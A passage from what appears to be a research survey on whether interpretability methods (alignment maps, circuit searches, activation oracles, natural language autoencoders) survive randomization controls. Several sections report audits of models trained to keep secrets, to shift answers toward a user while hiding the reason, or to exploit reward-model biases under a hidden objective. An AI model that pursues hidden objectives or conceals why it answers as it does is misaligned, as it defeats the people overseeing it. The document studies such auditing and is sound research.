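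Sutter and colleagues got more striking results with language models. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification, the name-completion task from the circuit test of SAEs, and intervened at the middle layer. In this task, the text mentions John and Mary, and the model should complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The proposed algorithm checks which of the two people is giving and outputs the other one.

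With a RevNet as the map, IIA was 100% for randomly initialized models of every size. The two smallest models never learned the task, and their IIA was lower after full training than at random initialization. Sutter and colleagues suspect that late in training, these models' activations became concentrated in a few directions, which made the information harder to extract. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer RevNet gave almost perfect IIA at every stage, including random initialization. With linear maps, IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy and was close to perfect only when the model was fully trained.

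The perfect score on random models depended on the same names appearing in both the training and test sets, although no sentence appeared in both. When the team used different names in each set, they could no longer align the random 410-million-parameter model, even with a non-linear map. The trained model still reached 100% with a non-linear map and a reasonably high score with a linear one. The map for the random model had apparently learned to handle particular names.

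This stricter split is a useful control because it distinguishes the trained model from the random one without restricting the map, but it may not be enough for every task. The objects in hierarchical equality are random vectors, so nearly all the test objects were new to the map, and the map still scored over 80% on a random network.

### The case for linear maps and its limits

In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained two networks to decide whether (x₁ == x₂ and x₃ == x₄) or (x₃ == x₄ and x₅ == x₆) holds. They trained each network to use a different algorithm, so they knew which one it used. The first algorithm works out the two bracketed conditions and then checks whether either is true. The second works out whether x₃ == x₄, which appears in both conditions, and whether x₁ == x₂ or x₅ == x₆, and then checks that both results are true. The team tested both algorithms on each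 network's second layer.

| Algorithm the network uses | Linear map: IIA for that algorithm | Linear map: IIA for the other | Non-linear map: IIA for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets first | about 100% | about 75% | close to 100% |
| Shared equality | about 100% | about 65% | 100% |

The linear map identified the right algorithm both times, while the non-linear map could not distinguish the two. However, the training method had forced each variable into its own set of neurons, where a linear map can easily find it, and ordinary training does not guarantee this separation.

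This leads to what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map will miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, and there is growing evidence that such encodings exist, for example in recurrent networks. A map flexible enough to find them may itself supply an algorithm that the network doesn't use. The team knows of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy, a problem that researchers also failed to settle for probes. They are inclined to trust the linear results for indirect object identification because the scores rise with the model's ability, but they admit they can't justify this formally. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even these maps may have learned some of the task.

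The dilemma is less severe for some encodings that sound non-linear. For instance, language models represent the days of the week on a circle, but a circle lies in a plane, and a linear map can swap the whole plane at once.

### Dormant pathways and parasite features

Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned in 2023 that patching a linear subspace can create an illusion, because the patch may change the output through a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs. For example, in a made-up network with three neurons, neurons 1 and 3 both copy the input, which is −1 or 1, and neuron 2 is always 0. The output is 2h₂ + h₃, so neuron 1 has no effect on it. The patch replaces the activations' component along the direction (1, 1, 0).

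| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base after the patch | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The patch changes the output to the source's value, so it counts as a complete success under IIA. But neuron 3, which normally determines the output, still has its old value. The patch uses information from neuron 1, which the network ignores, to activate neuron 2, which is otherwise inactive. A researcher who trusted the result would look for the mechanism in the wrong place.

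Wu and colleagues, including some of the developers of DAS, published a reply in 2024. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu's group argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on one's definition of causality. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) highlight a more practical argument from the reply, that a DAS explanation still lets people predict and control the model's behaviour. This is a good answer for someone who wants to steer a model, but it doesn't help explain how the model reaches its answers when nobody intervenes, because the dormant neuron plays no part in that.

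*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) describes a related failure that doesn't need a dormant pathway. Suppose someone proposes that a language model chooses between "is" and "are" according to the gender of the subject, writing "the man is" but "the woman are". No competent model does this, but one may still have a direction in its activations that differs between men and women, and another that controls the verb's number. A linear map can combine the two into a single variable. Swapping this variable between a sentence about a man and one about a woman then changes the verb, so the proposed algorithm gets a high IIA.

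*Parasite Features* reports such cases in real models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The maps were linear, though slightly more flexible than rotations. Allowing only linear maps therefore rules out the lookup table but not every false alignment. It would help to test algorithms known to be wrong, as in the gender example, and to report their scores alongside the favoured algorithm's score.

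Some proponents of causal abstraction agree that a single IIA score is not informative enough. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), who include Geiger, recommend identifying the inputs for which an alignment works. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to compute "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃" from three yes-or-no conditions, and it reached 99.7% accuracy. Using DAS, they found a location in a middle layer that seemed to represent the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78.

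Li and colleagues then grouped the inputs so that swaps within each group worked almost every time. The value of "o₁ and o₂" was always false in one group and always true in the other. In the first group, the final answer was therefore the same as o₃, so a location that tracked only o₃ looked like one that tracked the answer. This split showed that the proposed algorithm needed "o₁ and o₂" as a separate variable. Repeating the procedure recovered the full structure of the computation.

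This is a good way to interpret a middling score on a model that does the task. It does little to guard against an overly flexible map, because such a map can reach an IIA of 100%, which leaves no failures to group.

### Thousands of circuits for one small network

Researchers using DAS start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Others first search the network for a circuit, a subset of its neurons and connections that produces the behaviour of interest, and then try to work out what each part computes. Papers usually refer to "the" circuit for a task, as if there were only one.

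Méloux and colleagues checked this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example was a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. For every possible circuit, they deleted the rest of the network and tested whether the circuit still computed XOR without errors. They then listed every interpretation of the circuit's neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations.

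They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total. They also searched in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR. Both fitted the network with an IIA of 100%, in 159 different ways.

Another XOR network in the same paper illustrates where the ambiguity comes from. One neuron in its first hidden layer is most active when both inputs are 0 and least active when both are 1. To interpret it as a logic gate, one has to choose a threshold above which its activation counts as 1.

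| Inputs | Activation | Threshold at −0.003 | Threshold at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One of them 1 | between the thresholds | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

With the lower threshold, the neuron computes "not both", and with the higher one, it computes "neither". Either interpretation gives a consistent account of how the network computes XOR.

Some of the explanations don't meaningfully conflict. In the same network, two interpretations differ only in the gate they assign to the output neuron, and those gates give different outputs only when both input neurons are 0, which never happens under either interpretation. The total of 45,543 therefore overstates how much the explanations conflict, although the difference between "not both" and "neither" is real.

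The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one minimal alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The team also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

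Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Unused capacity is probably one reason so many explanations fit. A language model uses the same neurons for many tasks, so fewer explanations might fit it, but nobody can list all of its circuits to check.

Méloux and colleagues also looked at random networks that happened to compute a logic gate without any training, and again found several explanations for the same network. Unlike the random networks that Sutter and colleagues studied, these could do the task, so finding an XOR circuit in one that computes XOR is not a false positive. The result indicates that the ambiguity doesn't depend on training, so a comparison with random networks would not remove it.

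Researchers can test a proposed circuit in a language model by comparing it with randomly chosen circuits. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues did this in 2024 for published circuits, and some passed. Such a test can show that a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than an arbitrary set of parts would. It can't rule out a different circuit that does equally well, because there are so many possible circuits that a random draw is unlikely to include one of the few good alternatives.

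## Language models that describe activations

A flexible alignment map can supply an algorithm that the network doesn't use. A verbalizer is even more capable of this, because it is a complete language model with its own knowledge of the world. Suppose a target model is given the text "My name is Maria Silva", and a verbalizer, given the activations, describes the speaker as Brazilian. The target model may have inferred this, or the verbalizer may have recovered the name from the activations and guessed the country itself. In the second case, the description would only reveal what text the target was given.

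### Four ways to put activations into words

The simplest verbalizers need no training. *Patchscopes* (2024) gives a general framework for them, and a typical case works like this:

1. The target model reads a text, and the researcher records one token's activation at one layer.
2. A second model, usually a copy of the target, receives an unfinished sentence such as "The name of the city is". The researcher inserts the recorded activation into this model as it runs.
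3. The second model continues the sentence, and the researcher reads the continuation as a description of the activation.

The second model (the verbalizer) has not been trained to read activations inserted in this way. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT), a method by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, trains it to do so. According to Barez and colleagues, a proprietary language model writes prompts that give the target model an attribute, such as talking like a pirate, and writes questions and answers about that attribute. The target processes each prompt, and the verbalizer learns to answer the questions from the target's activations.

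Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to about a million examples. Their oracles learn to answer questions about a model's instructions and yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive. They also learn to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations they receive. Each activation vᵢ from the target goes into the oracle at a placeholder token, where it changes the oracle's own activation hᵢ to

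hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ/‖vᵢ‖.

The formula rescales the inserted activation to the length of the one already there, so the same oracle can read activations from different layers.

All this training needs questions with known answers. At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of a verbalizer, which turns an activation h into a description, and a reconstructor, which turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training minimizes the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², and researchers report the result as explained variance, as they do for SAEs. There are two stages:

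1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. Explained variance reaches about 0.3 to 0.4.
2. The verbalizer writes new descriptions, and reinforcement learning rewards those that bring the reconstructor closest to h. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its earlier style. Explained variance rises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

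### What the text alone can do

Li and colleagues tested Patchscopes and LIT on a task from earlier papers that involves answering factual questions, such as what currency the United States uses. The table gives the accuracies for Llama 3, including their input-only baseline (the same model without the activations).

| Question | LIT | Patchscopes | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
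| Food's country | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

On another model, Ministral, the averages were 0.61, 0.27 and 0.68. LIT did significantly better than the text alone on both questions about athletes, but not overall. The scoring also favoured the verbalizers, because the answer had to appear within 20 tokens and a model that reads plain text tends to be wordier.

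The tie between LIT and the baseline shows that this benchmark can't distinguish a verbalizer that reads the target's knowledge from one that uses only the text. LIT could have used the activations and still tied, because the baseline model is a copy of the target. When the baseline reads the text, it computes much the same activations and can draw on the same knowledge.

Li and colleagues next checked whether a verbalizer could recover the input text from the activations. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15, then gave the reconstructed text, without any activations, to an ordinary Llama 3 and asked it the same questions. When the reconstruction used the activations of every token, accuracy averaged 0.64, the same as LIT's. Reconstructions from a single token's activation were worse, but with them Llama 3 still matched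 Patchscopes on about half of the questions.

In text inversion, the verbalizer recovers the text around an activation and answers from that text, without using anything else that the target computed. The experiment shows that text inversion could explain LIT's scores, but not that LIT works this way. LIT still did better on the athletes' sports, 0.84 against 0.76.

### When the two models know different facts

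To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target on biographies of invented people, which the verbalizer never saw. In the original dataset, each person's attributes matched what their name suggested. A second version shuffled the attributes among the people, and a third used made-up names and attributes. LIT named the right country for 72% of people in the original version, 3% in the shuffled version and none in the made-up one. With activations from the shuffled version, the verbalizer's answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the target had learned, so it was apparently guessing from the names.

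In the reverse experiment, they taught made-up facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. A faithful verbalizer should then fail, because the target's activations don't contain the facts. LIT's accuracy averaged 0.27 over six attributes, compared with 0.24 when both models had learned the facts. Patchscopes averaged 0.37, compared with 0.35. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers were probably lucky guesses. Even so, both methods should have scored lower when the target hadn't learned the facts, and neither did.

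The failures on shuffled and made-up facts are weaker evidence against verbalizers, because a fact stored in a model's weights may not appear in its activations every time the model reads a name. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on their own version of the shuffled dataset. The models answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so the knowledge was brittle. For the open models, activation oracles named about 14% of the attributes, compared with about 5% for untrained verbalizers. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracles named 35%. The oracles had trained only on activations from the original models, so their improvement over untrained verbalizers is evidence that they read at least some facts from the activations.

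### Secrets that the text doesn't contain

A cleaner test uses models trained to keep a secret. In the game Taboo, a model gives hints about a word without saying it. Researchers fine-tune a separate copy of a model for each secret word, then apply a verbalizer that was not trained on any of these copies. If the prompt and the model's reply don't reveal the word, the verbalizer can get it only from the activations or by a lucky guess.

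On 20 such copies of Gemma-2-9B, Karvonen and colleagues' oracle recovered the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On a task where the model secretly followed encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%, but prompting alone did better than both.

NLAs can also recover the secret word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied unchanged NLAs to twelve Taboo models, and the descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of token positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and gave the difference to an NLA, which recovered the word for most of the models.

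Narrow fine-tuning may leave unusually clear traces, so these results might not hold for knowledge a model acquires in ordinary training. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues reduced this problem by using Taboo models whose fine-tuning data was 90% general conversation.

A verbalizer can also miss a secret that is plainly there. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B on Taboo and trained a new oracle on each copy. One might expect such an oracle to become a specialist in its own model. On the models that gave hints, in the version trained purely on Taboo, it did worse than the others:

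| Training of the oracle | Secret word recovered |
|---|---|
| On the original model | 94% |
| On a model with a different secret | 71% |
| On a model with the same secret | 35% |

A simple probe could find the secret word inside the oracle that failed to report it. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout training but never helped answer a question. An oracle's failure to mention something is therefore weak evidence that the target doesn't represent it.

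### Oracles without activations

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a 2026 study of the released oracles for Qwen3 models, set three tasks on which text inversion can't help. The oracles were at or near chance on all of them:

- Given an arithmetic problem, the oracle had to predict the target's answer before the target wrote any of it. It produced the same few numbers whatever the problem was.
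- The target had changed its answer to suit the user and then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't reliably distinguish this reasoning from reasoning that the user hadn't influenced.
- The target worked on a puzzle with a missing piece of information, and the oracle had to say what was missing. It never did. When it received activations for identical phrases from complete and incomplete puzzles, it gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases.

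The researchers also asked about topics that Chinese models censor, such as Falun Gong and the 1989 events at Tiananmen Square. The oracle sometimes revealed more with no activations injected than with the target's activations. It is a fine-tuned copy of the censored model, so its weights contain the same facts. Fine-tuning had apparently loosened the censorship. Without the no-activation control, the oracle's answers would have looked like hidden knowledge read from the target.

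The study recommends this no-activation control as a standard check. It detects answers that come from the verbalizer's own knowledge, but it can't detect text inversion, because a verbalizer needs the activations to recover the text. Detecting text inversion requires a different control, such as comparing the verbalizer with a model that reads the text, or testing it on identical phrases from different contexts.

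Some of the oracles' successes survived the controls. The oracles could detect slight steering, in which researchers add a vector to the target's activations, before it visibly changed the target's writing. They also did better at explaining why a model had abandoned a line of reasoning. But when the researchers edited the earlier reasoning, the correct new explanations mostly repeated keywords from the text just before the activations.

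In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue that the result on answers changed to suit the user is largely an artefact of the scoring. The oracles tend to answer "no" to everything, which puts their accuracy near chance even if they lean less strongly towards "no" when "yes" is right. On a similar task, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, but its AUROC, which ignores this bias, was 0.83. The earlier researchers also computed an AUROC, but it was only 0.60 on their 20 examples, so the bias may not fully explain their result.

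Bauer and colleagues tried to make text inversion less useful during training. They replaced the question-and-answer data from LIT with questions built in three steps:

1. The target model writes out its reasoning on a problem.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits the reasoning into an earlier and a later part.
3. It writes a question about the later part that is hard to answer from the earlier text but that the activations for that text might plausibly answer.

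On their benchmark, where 0 is chance, this change alone raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. Using activations from several layers, training on text the target had written, and injecting the activations more strongly raised it to 0.435. The new oracle did considerably better on the part of the benchmark that gives an oracle identical tokens from different contexts and checks whether its answers differ.

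The weak point of this method is that a language model judges which questions are hard to answer from the text. Bauer and colleagues once trained a model on the full preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They mention this only in a footnote because they weren't confident in the result. But when asked why a model backtracks, the original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 with the last 50 activations, better than Qwen3-8B with the full text.

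Even a useful oracle makes many mistakes, and it doesn't reliably indicate which answers are wrong. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) found that agreement among 20 sampled answers helped identify correct ones, but the oracle's stated confidence did not. Bauer and colleagues also found agreement useful on Taboo, where accuracy rose from 46.6% for a single answer to 94.3% when at least eight of ten samples agreed. Only about a fifth of the cases met that threshold.

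### What reconstruction rewards

An NLA's description must carry some information about an activation to help reconstruct it, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the description can still be wrong. If the verbalizer always wrote "Paris" for activations about Tokyo and "Tokyo" for activations about Paris, the reconstructor could learn to swap them back, and the reconstruction would be just as good.

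Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions contain a code hidden in their wording or order. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Explained variance fell only slightly, so the descriptions don't rely much on exact wording. These tests would miss a consistent swap, such as writing "Tokyo" for Paris and "Paris" for Tokyo, because the changes preserve it.

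A causal experiment is better evidence that the words have their ordinary meaning. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description of the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations. The model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme and usually chose "mouse" or "house". However, the change succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd.

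Many claims in the descriptions were nevertheless false. Given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA might name a source that the text never mentions. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, but only 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false.

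Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims made by the four NLAs that Anthropic released. Yet a language model that saw only a description could pick the text's real continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. The descriptions contained a lot of information about the text, much of it in statements that weren't literally true.

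These percentages measure agreement with the text, so an accurate description of a guess encoded in the model's activations counts as unsupported if the text doesn't imply it. But this can't explain most of the errors. For example, when a text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one NLA produced three different names, all wrong.

Reconstruction can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues show that for activations of length one, the lowest expected error is

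2 − 2‖μ(z)‖,

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that might have produced the description z. Suppose activations point left, right, up or down with equal probability. The description "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the error stays at 2 and the verbalizer gains nothing by writing it. Lek and colleagues' alternative rewards descriptions for narrowing down the whole range of possible activations. It slowed the growth of unsupported claims, but it still doesn't require claims to be true.

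An independent experiment cited by Lek and colleagues tested how much reconstruction depends on the descriptions being true. The researchers trained one NLA on Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way. For another, they asked Claude to write false statements about each text instead of its best guesses, then ran reinforcement learning as normal.

| Descriptions used at the start | Explained variance: before reinforcement learning | Explained variance: after | Plausible claims: before | Plausible claims: after |
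|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from falsehoods eventually reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, though more than 99% of its claims were implausible. This may be partly because Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when it made up everything else. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's guesses, which describes the end of the text, still reached 0.67. The false statements may also have varied with the text in ways the reconstructor could learn to decode.

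Training did remove some kinds of nonsense. When every starting description ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. It was the same for every activation, so it used up space without helping the reconstructor. A false statement that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, so there is no reason for training to remove it. The experiment used one small model and relatively little data, and its normal NLA was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models.

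High explained variance therefore guarantees that the description depends on the activation and that this particular reconstructor can use it, but not that any single claim is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) so judges faithfulness claim by claim. A good reconstruction also doesn't show that the description goes beyond the input, since quoting the text would help the reconstructor too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some quoting, though the limit of about 500 tokens prevents an NLA from copying a long text in full. Training an NLA on a network with random weights, whose activations also preserve much of the text, would help show how much of the score depends on what the target has learned.

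The source of the information is also unclear in the most impressive test of NLAs, in which a language model investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Researchers had trained this version on fictional documents about biases in the reward models that score AI answers, and then trained it to exploit those biases secretly. With an NLA, the investigator could find the root cause without access to the training data. But the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights already held information from the fictional documents. An investigator may not care whether the clue came from the activations or from the NLA, but the result needs a control to count as evidence that NLAs read activations. The control would give the same NLA activations from an unaltered model.

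### Better than reading the text?

Developers already use NLAs in audits before releasing models, so it matters whether an auditor can learn more from the descriptions than from the transcript. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. The model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text, for almost every phrasing of the questions. The activations apparently contained inferences that the model couldn't report when asked directly.

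Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the text contained clues that Qwen missed. The strength of a text-only baseline therefore depends on the model reading the text. With longer training, the NLAs' descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period even as reconstruction continued to improve, perhaps because other details helped the reconstructor more. Bazzani and Mossing made the descriptions' claims more accurate by adding a short final phase of training that rewarded true statements about the text and penalized false ones.

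In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used a stronger reader and studied behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, it made the mistake only once in 30. Opus 4.8 had to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. It always saw the transcript, and in some conditions it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. None of these tools improved its predictions on either of the two main models tested, and results were similar with predictors from OpenAI and Google.

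The tools changed individual predictions, but the improvements and new mistakes cancelled out. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour. When the edit changed the behaviour, however, they stated that causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

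## Design features the failures share

The seven cases range from fixed formulas to whole language models, but in every control researchers kept most of the set-up, degraded one part and checked whether the result changed. The table gives one informative control for each case.

| Case | Held fixed | Degraded | What stayed much the same | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | Image, architecture, early layers | Learned weights of the last layers | Saliency map | The method, for explaining the choice of class |
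| Relevance propagation, z⁺ rule | Image and network | The class to explain, replaced by a random one | Saliency map | The method, for explaining the choice of class |
| Probes | Activations and probe | Labels, replaced by a random tag for each word | Accuracy of MLP probes | Mainly the metric |
| Attention weights | Trained model and its hidden states | The attention weights themselves | Prediction | Disputed, because the control had faults too |
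| SAEs | Text and SAE design | Learned weights of the transformer | Auto-interpretability score | Mainly the metric |
| Causal abstraction | Task and proposed algorithm | Learned weights of the network | IIA with a non-linear map | The method, if the map is flexible enough |
| Verbalizers | Question and text | Activations, left out entirely | Accuracy on factual questions | The benchmark, and sometimes the method |

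Guided Backpropagation and the z⁺ rule are the only cases where the method's own output is clearly at fault. For probes and SAEs, other scores computed on the same method, such as code length for probes and token entropy for SAEs, did separate trained networks from random ones.

### Five candidate predictors

It would be useful to recognize a method that is likely to fail before anyone runs the control. Five design features are plausible warning signs:

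- **Pass-through:** the input reaches the output, or at least the explainer, without help from the learned weights.
- **Capacity:** the explainer is powerful enough to work out the answer itself.
- **Search:** the method considers so many candidates that some will fit by chance.
- **Plausibility:** people judge success by how sensible or readable the result looks.
- **Blind score:** the score contains no term that depends on what training changed.

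The next table applies them to the seven cases and to three methods that passed a randomization test. The last method, from *The Signs Were Always There*, detects concepts from the signs of a language model's activations.

| Method | Pass-through | Capacity | Search | Plausibility | Blind score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relevance propagation, z⁺ rule | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly |
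| Probes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Attention weights | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| SAEs | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Causal abstraction and circuits | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Verbalizers | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Passed: plain gradient | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Passed: Grad-CAM | Partly | No | No | Yes | No |
| Passed: sign patterns | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |

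### Pass-through and capacity

Pass-through fits six of the seven failures and is easiest to see in saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues note that for a linear model with random weights, the plain gradient returns white noise, while Integrated Gradients, which multiplies by the input, returns a noisy version of the image.

Probes, SAEs, alignment maps and verbalizers all get information about the input through the activations, because even a random network gives different words different activations. How much this helps depends on how much the words alone determine the answer. In Zhang and Bowman's experiments, an untrained network came within three points of the best trained one at tagging parts of speech, but was eight points behind at supertagging, which uses 1,327 tags to describe how a word can combine with its neighbours.

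Attention weights don't fit, because they are not a copy of the input in any useful sense. PatternNet, a saliency method that Sixt and colleagues analysed alongside relevance propagation, doesn't fit well either. On the backward pass it replaces each neuron's weights w with a pattern

a = Cw / (wᵀCw),

where C is the covariance of the neuron's inputs over the dataset. Multiplying by C pulls every pattern towards the direction in which the inputs vary most. Suppose the variance is nine times as large along the first axis as along the second. Two neurons with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but their patterns point along (9, 1) and (9, −1), which are only about 13 degrees apart. After several layers the map tends towards a single direction, and the later layers have little influence on it. The learned weights drop out here too, but statistics of the dataset take their place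 instead of the image.

The capacity of a separately trained explainer is a factor for probes, alignment maps and verbalizers, but not for saliency formulas or attention weights, which involve no such explainer. SAEs are a borderline case because their trained parts can compensate for frozen ones and a language model writes the descriptions.

Hewitt and Liang point out that a powerful enough probe, given enough data, can learn any task from a representation that loses no information about its input. High capacity is therefore a problem when combined with pass-through, where the input survives in the activations and the explainer works out the answer from it. The proof that a perfect alignment map always exists relies on the same two conditions. Capacity is less of a concern when the input doesn't contain the answer, as in the Taboo game.

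An explainer's ability to fit random labels also depends on its input. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe tagged words with 97.2% accuracy from ELMo's first layer and 96.6% from its second, but its selectivity (that accuracy minus its accuracy when each word is assigned a random tag) was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. The probe was equally powerful on both layers, but word identity is probably easier to read from the first, which would explain the lower selectivity there.

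### Search, plausibility and blind scores

Searching over many candidates is a problem for SAEs, where sparse probing picks the best of tens of thousands of latents, and for circuits, where one tiny network had more than 45,000 valid explanations. It doesn't explain why saliency formulas fail, because they don't search. Fitting an alignment map is also a search, but over a continuous range of maps, and in that case it is hard to separate the effect of the search from the effect of the maps' capacity.

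Plausibility matters most where the result is a picture or a piece of text, and it is still a common standard. For *Position*, a 2026 critique of explainability research, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Respondents could choose several answers about how they had checked their explanations. 44.1% had compared them with expert knowledge, 38.2% had used sanity checks, and 23.5% had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. But researchers judge probes by accuracy and alignment maps by IIA, and these objective measures also gave misleading results.

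*The Signs Were Always There* includes a striking plot that a control ruled out in time. It showed every activation of a language model across the layers for twenty prompts, and the activations formed a diamond lattice that widened with depth. Models with random weights produced the lattice too, so training could not have created it. Training had changed only the pattern inside the lattice, and the paper then studied individual activations instead.

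The hardest predictor of failure to assess is a score that doesn't depend on what the model learned, because a score that does depend on it can be impossible to check against a random network. Explained variance is a clear example of the first kind, since it measures how well a sparse autoencoder (SAE) copies activations, whatever those activations do for the model. Heap and colleagues also computed a score of the second kind. It divides the rise in the language model's prediction error when SAE reconstructions replace the activations by the rise when zeros replace them. They note that this score is meaningful only for the trained model, since a random one predicts badly with or without the SAE.

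IIA is a counterexample in the other direction. It uses the network's output after each intervention, so it formally depends on the learned weights, yet a flexible map cancelled that dependence and reached 100% on random language models. Guided Backpropagation's formula also contains all the weights, but Nie and colleagues calculated that they mostly average out. In such cases, we can tell that a score is blind to the weights only after doing the mathematics or running the control, so calling it blind just restates the failure.

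### Do the predictors separate passes from failures?

None of the five features cleanly separates the methods that failed from those that passed unless it is defined loosely. Search is present in a method that passed, and so is plausibility, since Grad-CAM produces tidy, readable patches. Capacity is absent from all three methods that passed, but none of them uses a trained explainer, so the comparison can't show whether capacity matters. Pass-through separates the groups best, because it is fully present in six methods that failed and only partly present in those that passed. In the latter, a random convolutional filter can still leave edges in a gradient map, and Grad-CAM's patches follow the activations of the last convolutional layer.

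Counting rows is weak evidence anyway. Pairs of methods that differ in one respect are more convincing, and several of them point to specific causes:

- Blocking negative gradients turns the plain gradient, which gives noise on a random network, into Guided Backpropagation, which gives the image.
- Stopping positive and negative relevance from mixing makes DeepLIFT insensitive to later layers.
- Replacing a linear probe with an MLP raises accuracy on random tags from 71.2% to 92.8%.

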